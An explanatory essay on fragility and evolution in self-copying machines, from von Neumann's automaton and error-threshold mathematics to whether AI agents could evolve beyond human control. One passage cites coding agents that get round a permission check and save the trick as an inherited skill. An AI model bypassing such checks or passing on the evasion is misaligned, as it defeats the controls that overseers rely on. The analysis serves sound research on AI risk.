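# Fragility and evolution in machines that copy themselves: from von Neumann's automaton to AI agents

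## The question and the ideas it needs

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a detailed design for one in the 1940s, on a grid of simple cells. Programmers have since written many small programs that copy themselves inside a computer's memory. Such machines interest biologists because a population of them can evolve. If the copies differ, and some leave more copies than others, the population changes over the generations without anybody planning it.

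Researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence could evolve in the same way. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI systems may soon meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution and would then be hard to control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that the three overstate how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stood by their warning and called for regulation before the danger becomes obvious.

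An older observation about self-copying machines is relevant to this dispute. Complicated machines break easily, and a machine that breaks whenever it changes is unlikely to evolve.

### The argument from fragility

A working machine depends on many parts that fit together, so changing one at random usually makes the machine work worse or stop. AI systems are very complicated machines, so if they copied themselves with errors, nearly all the altered copies would fail. Failed copies leave no offspring, so only the unaltered ones would persist and the population would stay roughly the same. On this view, copying errors would hardly ever turn AI systems into strange new forms, because almost every series of changes leading to a new form would include a machine that doesn't work.

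The argument draws much of its strength from the number of possible programs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) counts the programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory and gets a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or loop forever. A tiny fraction would do anything, and a minuscule fraction of those would be AI systems able to design their own successors. The 2025 overview *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes a related weakness in existing designs for artificial life. Many of the mechanisms by which programs build and maintain themselves are symbolic and fragile, which makes them hard to combine with evolution. The overview suggests that "softer" materials, shaped by learning or evolution, might be less fragile. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are plausibly softer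 in this sense, so they need not be as fragile as older self-copying programs.

The counting argument has a gap because Harris's number covers all possible programs, whereas a copying error usually produces a close variant of one that already works. The share of working programs among these variants may be far higher than among all programs, and only measurement can establish that share for a given kind of machine.

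A population can also produce some altered copies that work even if most fail. Suppose one altered copy in ten thousand works. A population that produces a million altered copies then has about a hundred working variants, and if one of them copies itself faster than the rest, its descendants can eventually outnumber everything else. Whether a population lasts long enough to produce such a variant depends on its error rate and on how many offspring each parent leaves.

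The most serious problem with the fragility argument is that it assumes changes are random. Mutations in DNA are small and random, whereas Harris expects AI self-design to be strongly directed, with descendants that may have little in common with their parents after a single generation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues also expect AI systems to improve by design rather than by lucky accidents. A designer can make mistakes too, but a capable one tests its drafts and discards the broken ones before they count as offspring. The fragility argument therefore applies much better to random copying errors than to deliberate revision, and an AI population could change in both ways at once.

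### Replicators, descriptions and bodies

A bread recipe can stand in for the self-copying machine. A baker makes a loaf from a handwritten card, and a guest who likes the loaf copies the card to take home. The card is a *description*, stored instructions that are copied to the offspring and also guide the building of something. The loaf is the *body*, the working thing built from those instructions. Together, the card and loaf act as a *replicator*, which is anything that causes copies of itself to appear, where those copies can do the same. The chain of cards from the first baker to the latest guest is a *lineage*.

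If somebody drops the loaf, the fall is a *disturbance*, a change that something outside forces on a body. It damages the loaf but not the card, so the next loaf comes out whole. But if the guest writes "tablespoon" for "teaspoon" beside the salt when copying the card, every loaf from the new card will be too salty, and so will every loaf from later copies of that card. This error is a *mutation*, a change in what an offspring inherits, whatever caused it. Nobody asks for the recipe of an inedible loaf, so that branch of the lineage ends. A card with walnuts in place of raisins may still make bread that people want the recipe for. It is then a *viable variant*, a changed offspring that can itself reproduce.

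The definition includes "whatever caused it" because a mutation can be deliberate or accidental. A baker who finds that the loaf needs ten more minutes and pencils that on the card has made a deliberate mutation. If a splash of milk blots out a line, that is an accidental one.

Suppose guests copy a hundred cards, eighty of them exactly and twenty with one mistake each. *Copy fidelity*, the share of offspring that are exact copies of their parent, is 80%. If five of the twenty faulty cards still give bread that people ask about, *mutational robustness*, the share of mutations that leave a replicator working, is 25%. *Evolvability* is the capacity to produce inherited variants that selection can improve. These figures don't measure it, because robustness would be 25% whether the five mistakes were harmless misspellings or changes that produced promising new breads.

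The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" and defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he held that only genes are replicators in biological evolution, and he called the organism a "vehicle". His distinction between replicator and vehicle is close to the one between a self-copying machine's description and its body. Dawkins said the basic properties of replicators are longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. By longevity he chiefly meant that the information survives through its copies, even though each physical copy wears out.

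Nothing copies itself without outside help, so a recipe that needs a reader with a pen can still count as copying itself. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observes that viruses use the entire copying machinery of their hosts, and that humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. An AI system that depends on rented computers and on software it did not write can be a replicator in the same sense.

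### What natural selection needs

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) gave three requirements for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit their parents' success or failure. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin's 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, describes the three conditions as both necessary and sufficient.

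Lewontin's conditions for natural selection extend to machines because they don't specify how inheritance works. For inheritance, he required only a correlation between parent and offspring, which genes or culture could produce. He also did not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, natural selection is under way.

Without inheritance, success in one generation does not carry over to the next. If every baker improvises, some loaves each week are good and others bad, and the guests praise the good ones, but the next week's bread is no better. Lewontin gives a chemical example from the origin of life. Molecules that form without an earlier molecule as a template have no heredity, so selection has nothing to preserve, however stable some of them are.

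Without variation, there is nothing to select between. If a recipe that needs raisins is photocopied for a million kitchens, they all have the same recipe, and none of them can make it once the shops run out of raisins. Hintze applies this point to AI, arguing that a model that replicates by copying its own file exactly does not evolve.

In the remaining case, the cards differ and copies resemble their originals, but guests copy every card equally often, no matter how the bread tastes. Bad changes then build up as easily as good ones, and which versions become common depends only on luck.

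Selection can also act on things that do not copy themselves. Hintze gives the example of bus timetables, which engineers improve with genetic algorithms that generate variants, keep the best and vary them again. Much of the evolution in present-day AI works this way, with people or their software doing the copying.

The argument from fragility is compatible with most of this. It concerns the supply of viable variants. Mutations may be plentiful, but selection can't build on a mutation that kills its bearer. The three conditions also don't determine how far a population will evolve. For example, recipes that could vary only in their amount of salt would meet all three conditions but could never become recipes for a different dish.

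### Three meanings of drift

Writers on AI use "drift" for several processes, and fragility affects them differently.

*Genetic drift* is change in how common each variant is, caused by chance rather than selection. A set of ten recipe cards might have five with raisins and five with walnuts, all equally good. Ten guests each copy a card at random, and the old cards are thrown away. The new set might have six raisin cards and four walnut cards, and the next might have seven and three. Eventually one version takes over, although nobody preferred it. The effect is strongest in small populations. It needs viable variants, because a recipe that nobody can bake from does not stay in circulation long enough to become common by luck.

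*Behavioural drift* is gradual change, over generations, in what copies do or aim at. Chance can cause it, but so can selection, a copying process that errs more often in one direction, or a parent that deliberately redesigns its offspring. If a lineage of AI assistants became slightly more flattering with each version because users kept choosing the more flattering one, it would show behavioural drift with hardly any genetic drift. Hintze uses "drift" both for chance in evolution and for the loss of traits that selection does not maintain. He is describing behavioural drift when he warns AI readers that "what is not selected drifts away", so that a distant descendant would no longer be the same system.

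*Runaway change* is change across generations that continues with no internal limit and that no one steers. Behavioural drift is not runaway change if it levels off, or if a developer notices it and reverses it. If the argument holds, fragility would be an internal limit, a property of the machines themselves that stops them from changing far. Harris notes that humans still control the computing resources and so decide which programs run. This external limit would hold a lineage back even if its members were extremely robust.

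Part of the public dispute is about who controls selection. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human direction. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, makes the same distinction between domestication and going feral, and counts current methods of improving AI by variation and selection as domestication. The distinction is not sharp. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits their chances of catching rare catastrophic failures. A breeder may therefore control all reproduction and still miss a change in a trait that no test covers.

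### What an AI system can pass on

The recipe has one description in an obvious place, but an AI system has several things that could count as its description. Most current systems are built on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called its *weights*. *Training* adjusts those numbers in many small steps until the network does better on example data. *Fine-tuning* is further, usually shorter, training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. An *agent* is a language model (a network that produces text) together with software that turns its text into actions, such as running a command or editing a file.

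| What passes on | How the successor gets it | Where changes can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It receives a copy of the file | Deliberate alteration, fine-tuning, or a faulty copy |
| A program that trains a successor | It begins as an untrained network, which the program trains | Slips or edits when the parent writes the program out |
| Training data that the parent generates | It learns from the parent's output | Chance in the output, and whatever the successor fails to learn |
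| Surrounding code, prompts and memory | It starts up with the same files | Edits by the agent or its users, and outside text that the agent stores |

These routes can combine. For instance, Hintze considers a model that copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on inherited texts that vary. The routes also differ in where errors come from. Ordinary file copying is exact, but a language model that writes out its own description usually picks each piece of text at random from likely continuations, weighted by their probability, so it will sometimes pick wrongly. Hintze concludes that such a model reproduces imperfectly by construction.

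In the last row of the table, the body and the description are not fully separate, because a running agent can write to the memory that its successor will read. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that find the same trick for getting round a permission check. One produces an unsafe response and keeps nothing. The other acquires a mutation by saving the trick as a reusable skill. It earns a high score with the trick and uses it again, and a model that later trains on records of that work may inherit the shortcut.

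Inspecting the model alone could therefore miss much of what a lineage inherits. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole agentic system around the model.

The four kinds of inheritance are unlikely to be equally fragile. A misspelt word often stops a program from running, but a language model can usually follow a plain English prompt that contains the same misspelling. So an estimate of fragility for one row of the table can't be applied to the others, even within the same AI system.

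## Von Neumann's machine and the two ways it can fail

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) looked for a machine that could build others no simpler than itself. He noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only build simpler machines. He also noted that many living things descend from far simpler ancestors, so descendants need not be simpler. The book combines lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in 1949 with a manuscript he began in 1952. The philosopher Arthur Burks edited and completed both after von Neumann died in 1957.

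From the start, von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to evolve. He required that a self-reproducing machine be able to undergo inheritable mutations, which excluded cases like a growing crystal, which also makes more of itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, he saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems.

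Von Neumann suspected that a machine below some critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. He guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of elementary parts but admitted he had no good estimate.

### Four parts and a description

In the lectures, the machine floats among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles. It has three components. The *constructor*, A, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The *copier*, B, turns any description into two identical copies of it. The *control*, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.

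Let X stand for some machine and φ(X) for its description. When the machine receives φ(X), it works through these steps:

1. C starts B, which turns φ(X) into two copies.
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one of the copies.
3. C ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The result is X together with φ(X). If X is the machine itself, A + B + C, the machine builds another A + B + C and attaches φ(A + B + C), so the offspring can reproduce in the same way. Von Neumann pointed out that this is not circular, because he first defined A, B and C to work for any X and only then chose an X that contains them. In this version the parent gives away its only remaining description, and Burks noted that B must make three copies if the parent is to be able to reproduce again.

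The fourth part, D, can be any machinery that reproduction does not require, for example a calculator. If an A + B + C carries the description φ(A + B + C + D), its offspring is an A + B + C + D with the same description. The offspring is more complicated than its parent, so the design avoids the decline in complexity that von Neumann wanted to escape. The extra complexity comes from the description, so a line of machines can keep growing more complicated only if something keeps changing the descriptions.

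A reads the machine's description as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. The copying step is necessary because a description cannot contain a complete description of itself. In his later design on a grid, von Neumann described a machine by giving the state of every cell in a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high. With separators, this description takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells, more than twice the rectangle's αβ, so it cannot fit inside the machine it describes. Copying avoids this problem because a copier of fixed size can copy a description of any length.

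Von Neumann gave two reasons for having the machine work from a description instead of scanning its own body. First, scanning a part means sending a signal into it and observing the response, and in a working machine that signal may set off other parts and change the part being scanned, whereas a description stays the same while the machine reads it. Second, he suspected that a machine that worked out its own description by scanning itself would run into logical paradoxes of self-reference.

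This arrangement resembles heredity in living cells. History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata* quotes a September 1948 lecture in which von Neumann compared the instructions to a gene and the copier to the duplication of genetic material. James Watson and Francis Crick did not publish the structure of DNA until 1953.

### The machine on a grid

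Floating parts pose awkward problems of movement and contact that have little to do with the logic of reproduction. Von Neumann took a suggestion from the mathematician Stanisław Ulam and moved the machine to an infinite grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states. At each tick of a clock, all cells update together by the same rule, which determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its four neighbours.

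| Kind of state | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Empty space |
| Transmission | 16 | Wires of two types, "ordinary" and "special", which carry pulses in one of four directions |
| Confluent | 4 | Junctions that combine, delay or split pulses |
| Sensitized | 8 | Brief intermediate stages while a blank cell turns into a wire or junction |

Pulses carry information, and they also create and erase wires and junctions. A short sequence of pulses entering a blank cell turns it into a wire or a junction, depending on the sequence's pattern. Burks (1969) explains in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* that a pulse from a special wire turns an ordinary wire or a junction back into blank space, and a pulse from an ordinary wire does the same to a special one. The machine reproduces without moving anything except signals. It extends a long arm of wires into empty territory and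 sends pulses down it, which set the cells there to the states listed in its description.

Von Neumann left the design unfinished. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first working version in 1994, and Pesavento described it the following year in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. They added three states to the original 29 so that signals could cross without interfering. The machine's body has 6,329 non-blank cells, and its description is a tape, a single row of 145,315 cells. One act of reproduction takes about 63 billion steps. A computer running a thousand steps a second would need two years to make one copy, and Pesavento and Nobili had not seen their machine reproduce when the article appeared. By 2008 a faster algorithm had cut the time to a few minutes on a desktop computer. That year William Buckley published a replicator that works with the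 original 29 states. Its body has 18,589 cells and its tape has 294,844.

In Pesavento's account, the machine uses the description twice. It first reads where the new tape should go and measures the length of its own tape. It then goes back over the tape and copies it one bit at a time. Next, it reads the building instructions in groups of five bits, which now stand for movements of the arm and kinds of cell. When the new body is complete, the arm sends a pulse to start it.

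The tape has about 23 times as many cells as the body. A random change to one of the roughly 152,000 cells in the tape and body combined would hit the tape about 96% of the time. The effects of random errors in this machine therefore depend mostly on what happens when the description changes.

### Errors in the description

Von Neumann used "mutation" for a random change to one element anywhere in the machine, including its body. A change to the body alone is better called a disturbance. The table shows his cases and one he did not list, damage to the body of D, which follows from the design.

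| Where the change falls | What the parent does | What its descendants inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Body of A, B or C | Usually fails to make a complete copy | Usually nothing, because there are none |
| Body of D | Reproduces as before, with a damaged D | The original D |
| Description of A, B or C | Builds a machine with a changed A, B or C | The change, but the offspring is sterile |
| Description of D | Builds a machine with a new version, D′ | D′, in every later generation |

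Von Neumann concluded that a random mutation is "most probably lethal" but can also be harmless to reproduction and inheritable. He judged this from the layout of the machine and gave no calculation. In his 1949 lectures he said that a change in the description of A, B or C makes the next generation sterile, but in the later manuscript he wrote, slightly more cautiously, "presumably sterile".

By von Neumann's own account, the chance that a mutation is lethal depends on how much of the description concerns D. Pesavento and Nobili's machine has no D, so every inherited change affects either the machinery of reproduction or the instructions for placing the offspring. Suppose we added a D with a description nine times as long as the rest of the tape. About 90% of single changes to the tape would then affect D, and the offspring could still reproduce, provided that the altered D did not interfere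 with the other parts. A mutation in that machine would therefore not be "most probably lethal". The same holds for any replicator whose copying machinery is a small part of the whole.

However, a machine that can still reproduce after a mutation has not necessarily improved. If the machine also builds a calculator, a random change to the calculator's description will nearly always break the calculator but leave the machine able to reproduce. Its descendants will inherit the broken calculator, and selection will not remove it unless calculating helps the machine reproduce.

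The artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), objected to the claim about sterility. Changes to the constructor, he argued, need not make the offspring sterile. Following an altered description through two generations makes the point clearer. Suppose an error turns the description φ into φ′. The parent's constructor is still the old one, A. It reads φ′ and builds an offspring with a changed constructor, A′, and the offspring receives φ′ as well. When the offspring reproduces, A′ has to read φ′. There are three possible outcomes:

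- A′ builds another A′, and the new type breeds true.
- A′ builds a machine with yet another constructor, A″. The lineage has then changed twice after a single copying error.
- A′ builds something that does not work, and the line ends. This is the case von Neumann had in mind.

The first outcome is plausible because a constructor that can build any machine has abilities it does not need for building itself. If A′ misreads an instruction that never occurs in φ′, it will still reproduce perfectly. The argument does not show how often this happens, which depends on the details of the machine. But it does show that dividing the machine into a fixed core and a changeable D is not enough to determine which mutations are lethal.

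A change in D is simpler because D plays no part in reading the description. The offspring has the same constructor as its parent, so it reads φ′ the same way and builds the same D′. Von Neumann could therefore be confident that such a change is inherited intact.

Some errors fit none of his cases neatly. The description also contains the coordinates for placing the offspring, and a mistake there could put a sound offspring on top of its parent. An error in the description can also disable the parent. Pesavento's tape marks its beginning, middle and end with the bits 11011, and the machine measures the tape by reading until it reaches the end marker. If an error destroyed that marker, the parent would run past the end and never finish the job.

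Conversely, a damaged constructor that still builds, but slightly wrongly, will produce offspring with a faulty body and a correct description. If that offspring manages to reproduce, the next generation can have a correct body again. Damage to a copier may be worse, because a copier that sometimes writes a 0 for a 1 puts errors into the descriptions, which later generations inherit.

Von Neumann also considered inherited changes that are not random. He saw no difficulty in adding devices that would rewrite parts of the machine's description in response to earlier stimuli, so that its offspring would inherit some effects of its experience. He called this a step in the right direction but said it needed much more analysis. An AI agent does much the same thing when it saves a useful trick where its successor will find it. Von Neumann's estimate that mutations are mostly lethal does not cover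 such changes, because he assumed that a mutation hits an element at random.

### Collisions and stray signals

A machine with a perfect description can still fail if something disturbs its body. On von Neumann's grid this happens easily, because pulses can build and erase machinery as well as carry messages. A stray pulse that enters a blank cell can start turning it into a wire. A pulse of the wrong type that enters a working wire deletes it. Either accident can misdirect further pulses.

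Von Neumann therefore made it a precondition of reproduction that the area around the parent contain no other active machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that a machine can read its own tape but has no general way to find out what state an unfamiliar cell is in. It has to assume that the building site is blank, and it has no complete and systematic way to discover if that assumption is false. It can send signals to clear a site, but in some cases the right signal depends on what is already there. Being unable to identify the states of unfamiliar cells also severely limits its ability to repair itself or another machine.

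Burks notes that a half-built offspring could also interfere with its own construction, or even prevent its completion, if it became active. Von Neumann therefore had the parent build the offspring entirely out of resting cells and send the starting pulse only when the whole body was in place.

That pulse creates a new difficulty if the parent goes on to make a second offspring. Unless something changes the coordinates, the parent will try to build the second offspring where the first one stands. At best, von Neumann wrote, this would destroy the first offspring. He thought it more likely that the first offspring, by now active, would interfere with the work and cause "an unforeseeable class of malfunctions".

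His remedy was to space the machines apart. In the simplest scheme, each machine builds one offspring at a fixed offset (x, y), so the first machine's grandchild stands at (2x, 2y) from it and its great-grandchild at (3x, 3y). Any two machines in the line are at least y apart vertically, so if y is large enough to separate a parent from its offspring, it separates them all. The line never branches and only its newest member reproduces, so the first lethal error ends it.

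Machines that keep reproducing need a more elaborate rule. Every machine in the family must shift the coordinates for each new offspring, without letting any two bodies touch or any arm cross a body. Von Neumann thought suitable arithmetic could arrange this without much trouble, and he put off the details.

Spacing cannot keep machines apart for ever if their number keeps doubling at a constant rate. On this grid nothing spreads faster than one cell per step, so after *t* steps a machine's descendants can occupy at most about 2*t*² cells. If machines the size of Pesavento and Nobili's doubled in number every 63 billion steps, they would need more cells than this after 68 doublings. On an infinite grid they could still avoid each other for ever, but only by reproducing more and more slowly.

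Von Neumann regarded collisions as partly a product of the grid. Animals compete for space too, but they can move out of the way. His machines are fixed where their parent built them, and moving one would be about as complicated as reproducing it. He accepted this limitation to keep motion out of the model.

In a short passage at the end of his opening chapter, von Neumann observed that, according to the theory of natural selection, conflicts between independent organisms are an important mechanism of evolution. His machines could also come into conflict, so the same mechanism might operate among them. He added that the conditions for it might be "quite complicated" but deserved study.

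McMullin saw a dilemma here, because machines that are free to interact wreck each other, but preventing all interaction also prevents selection. The first claim fits what von Neumann wrote about collisions, but the second is too strong. Lewontin's example of bacteria in more broth than they can use shows that selection needs no contact between competitors. On von Neumann's grid, a machine with a shorter tape would copy it in less time, and its descendants could become an ever larger share of the population without touching those of other machines.

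Selection of that kind favours short, quick machines, so it would tend to remove D, the part von Neumann wanted to grow more complex. A larger D could spread only if its benefits outweighed the extra time needed to copy it. It might, for instance, help a machine defend its territory against a neighbour, but only if machines could meet without both being ruined.

### Where the claim of fragility comes from

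An online encyclopedia repeats the familiar claim that von Neumann's machines are too fragile to evolve, adding that the vast majority of perturbations make them fall apart. It cites McMullin's 2000 article. McMullin wrote that von Neumann knew his system would not evolve in practice. The argument about fragility concerns what happens to the machines' bodies when something disturbs them, and it is based on their design rather than on an experiment or a theorem about mutation.

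The word "perturbation" makes the two kinds of failure easy to confuse, because it could mean either a stray pulse or an error on the tape. A replicator could be destroyed by any collision and still have a description that tolerates most errors. We therefore can't infer what share of a machine's mutations are viable from the fact that nearly all disturbances destroy it.

Other writers agree that the machine's body is fragile. Pesavento, who had built one of these machines, wrote that their rigid determinism and lack of fault tolerance make them poor models of living beings. Freitas and Merkle call the grid highly susceptible to signal errors. *From Idea to Reality* says the design has no system for maintaining itself and would be very vulnerable to damage from outside. These judgments are based on how the machine works rather than on measured failure rates, but the mechanism is clear enough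 that they are probably right.

A fragile body still matters for evolution, because a machine that breaks before it reproduces leaves no offspring, however good its description. If disturbances are frequent, the population may die out before a useful mutation appears. Better shelter can let more offspring survive without any change to the machine. Shelter doesn't help with an intolerant description, because an inherited constructor that is broken stays broken even in a quiet environment.

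Not every self-copying pattern on a grid has this problem. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), evoloops, published in 1999, were the first patterns on such a grid to evolve by spontaneous variation and natural selection.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Before he designed the grid, von Neumann worked out in his Illinois lectures how reliable each component must be if a single error stops the whole machine. He took a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, and supposed it had to run for about seven hours between errors. It would perform about 10¹³ operations in that time, so a tube could fail no more than once in 10¹³ operations. For a brain, he assumed 10¹⁰ neurons, each firing ten times a second for sixty years, or about 2 × 10²⁰ operations without a fatal error. Vacuum tubes could not meet the first requirement,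 and he doubted that neurons could meet the second.

He concluded that organisms must survive in some other way. Engineers of the time made computers stop at the first error because a single fault is easy to find by testing half the machine, then half of the faulty half, and so on. This method fails when there are several faults at once. Von Neumann said that a living thing that stopped at its first error would not last a millisecond. An organism keeps working when an error is unimportant and bypasses the damaged part when it is serious. It declines only when too many permanent repairs and bypasses have accumulated.

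In January 1952 von Neumann returned to the problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), he asked how to build a dependable system when every component sometimes gives the wrong output, and proposed redundancy as the answer. According to the summary in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018), a designer can push the system's chance of error towards zero by adding enough redundancy.

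Suppose three components vote on a result, and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least two components are, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 1%, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time. But the part that counts the votes can also fail, and a single vote at the end is never more reliable than its counter, so the redundancy has to run through the whole system.

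This takes a lot of resources, and it works only if the components are fairly good to begin with. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because he had to assume neurons better than he could expect in a real brain to get acceptable reliability.

Spare parts would let a self-reproducing machine survive the failure of a single component. They would also make some mutations harmless, because an offspring that inherited one faulty part would have others to do the same work. This protection weakens over generations, because selection does not remove a broken spare that makes no difference to reproduction. A later fault in its working counterpart may then be fatal. Every extra part also lengthens the machine's description, so there are more places where copying errors can occur.

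The tape needs its own protection. Gács (1986) observed that information stored anywhere in a system with unreliable components decays unless something actively maintains it. Von Neumann's design doesn't check the tape against a second copy. A machine that kept three tapes and compared them before reproducing could correct most isolated errors, so it would copy itself more accurately and produce fewer variants.

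Voting protects less well against collisions because it relies on components failing independently. A neighbour's arm sweeping across a machine can overwrite a part and all its nearby spares together. To survive this, a machine would need to detect the damage and rebuild, which is very difficult in the 29-state grid.

Von Neumann had worked out only the deterministic grid in any detail when he died. According to Burks, he hoped eventually to study self-reproduction and evolution on a grid whose cells behave partly at random. Freitas and Merkle believe he meant this version to be less fragile than the deterministic one.

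## How much copying error a lineage can survive

Von Neumann thought that most random errors in a machine's description would be lethal, but he did not work out how many lethal errors a lineage could survive. That depends on how accurately each parent copies its description and how many offspring it makes.

### The chance of an exact copy

Suppose a description has *L* symbols, and the copier gets each one wrong with probability *u*, independently of the others. It copies one symbol correctly with probability 1 − *u*, and all *L* of them with probability

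*Q* = (1 − *u*)^*L*.

When *u* is small, the copy fidelity *Q* is very close to exp(−*uL*), where *uL* is the average number of errors per copy.

Suppose that every error is lethal and that each parent makes *k* offspring before it stops working. On average, *kQ* of them are exact copies, and only these can reproduce. The population tends to grow if *kQ* is above 1 and dies out if *kQ* is below 1. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, call *kQ* the replacement rate.

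If a description has 1,800 symbols and the copier gets one in 5,000 wrong (*u* = 0.0002), the average copy contains 0.36 errors, and *Q*, the probability that a copy is exact, is about 0.70. The lineage can persist only if each parent makes more than 1/0.70, or about 1.43, offspring on average. These figures are close to those for a small language model that Hintze followed, whose inherited program was 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, 43 of its 60 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 all carried lethal errors. Each parent made 20 offspring, far more than the lineage needed to survive these losses.

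Even with only two offspring per parent, the population would grow. The replacement rate is then about 1.4, and one machine has an expected 17 million descendants in the fiftieth generation, compared with about 10¹⁵ if copying were perfect. Lethal errors slow the growth a great deal and remove every variant, so all 17 million machines have the same description as their ancestor. Extreme fragility can therefore prevent a population from changing without keeping it small.

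A lineage can die out by chance even when each machine produces more than one viable offspring on average. If each parent makes two offspring and each offspring is viable with probability 0.70, a lineage that starts from a single machine has about a 19% chance of dying out. Most of that risk falls in the first few generations.

A lineage can tolerate more copying error if the parent survives the copying. Wylie and Shakhnovich (2012), in *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations*, modelled cells that divide in two, so that no untouched original remains. Such a population shrinks if each offspring receives on average more than ln 2 (about 0.69) lethal errors, which is the rule above with *k* = 2. If the original survives each copying and nothing else kills it, the population cannot shrink, however bad the copier is. A program that leaves its own file in place when it copies itself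 has this protection until somebody deletes the file.

### Errors that do no harm

Most replicators tolerate some errors. Let *v* be the share of errors that are harmless, which is the mutational robustness, and let the rest be lethal. Each symbol now suffers a lethal error with probability *u*(1 − *v*), so the share of offspring that are viable is about

exp(−*uL*(1 − *v*)).

If half of all errors are harmless, 84% of the offspring in the example are viable, and a parent needs to make only 1.2 offspring on average. About 70% of all offspring are still exact copies, and another 14% are viable variants, which did not exist when every error was lethal.

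A copier that makes more errors produces more of these variants, until additional errors destroy more variants than they create. If *v* is one half, viable variants peak at a quarter of all offspring when the average copy contains about 1.4 errors.

The formula also limits how long a description can be. With two offspring per parent and *u* = 0.0002, a lineage can maintain about 3,500 symbols if every error is lethal and about 35,000 if nine errors in ten are harmless. *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* gives the corresponding rule for viruses. When lethal mutations cause most of the damage, the highest mutation rate a virus can survive is its growth rate divided by the share of mutations that are lethal.

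The rule has a medical use, because drugs such as ribavirin can wipe out some viruses by making them mutate faster. A virus might escape by evolving a genome that tolerates more mutations. In *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010) modelled this and found that a higher mutation rate can favour such genomes, but that they are unlikely to greatly raise the mutation rate needed to make extinction certain.

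The formula assumes that errors act separately. In a machine with spare parts, errors that are harmless one at a time may be lethal together, in which case the formula overestimates the survival of copies with many errors.

### Eigen's error threshold

Many altered copies still work but reproduce more slowly. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how many errors selection can remove in that case. Suppose the best sequence reproduces *s* times as fast as every other sequence. Only a share *Q* of its offspring inherit it intact, so it keeps its place in the population only if *sQ* is greater than 1. Substituting exp(−*uL*) for *Q* gives

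*L* < ln(*s*)/*u*.

In the exact version, the accuracy per symbol must exceed the *L*th root of 1/*s* (*On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices*, 2014).

With *u* = 0.0002, a tenfold advantage can maintain a sequence of about 11,500 symbols, and a twofold advantage about 3,500. A 10% advantage can maintain only about 480, so a population would lose a description of 1,800 symbols that was 10% better than all the alternatives. The best description would still reproduce fastest, but errors would turn its offspring into inferior variants faster than selection could make up the loss.

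In Eigen's model, a population that crosses the error threshold loses the best sequence and then wanders among the possible sequences, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*. The population may still survive, because extinction depends on whether any type leaves at least one viable offspring per parent, while the error threshold depends on how the types compare with each other.

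In a model by Bull and colleagues, type A makes three offspring and type B makes two, but A loses twice as large a share of its offspring to mutation. A's mutant offspring are type B, and B's mutant offspring die. If B loses 10% of its offspring and A loses 20%, A leaves 2.4 offspring of its own type and B leaves 1.8, so A persists. If the losses rise to 30% and 60%, A leaves 1.2 and B leaves 1.4. The population keeps growing, but A disappears. B dies out only when it loses more than half its offspring.

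B reproduces more slowly, but it wins at high mutation rates because it is more robust to mutation. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) describes this effect, which is usually called survival of the flattest. The name pictures reproductive success as height on a landscape. A population on a broad, low hill can beat one on a sharp peak because its mutants lose less reproductive success. When copying is error-prone, selection can therefore favour descriptions that tolerate errors.

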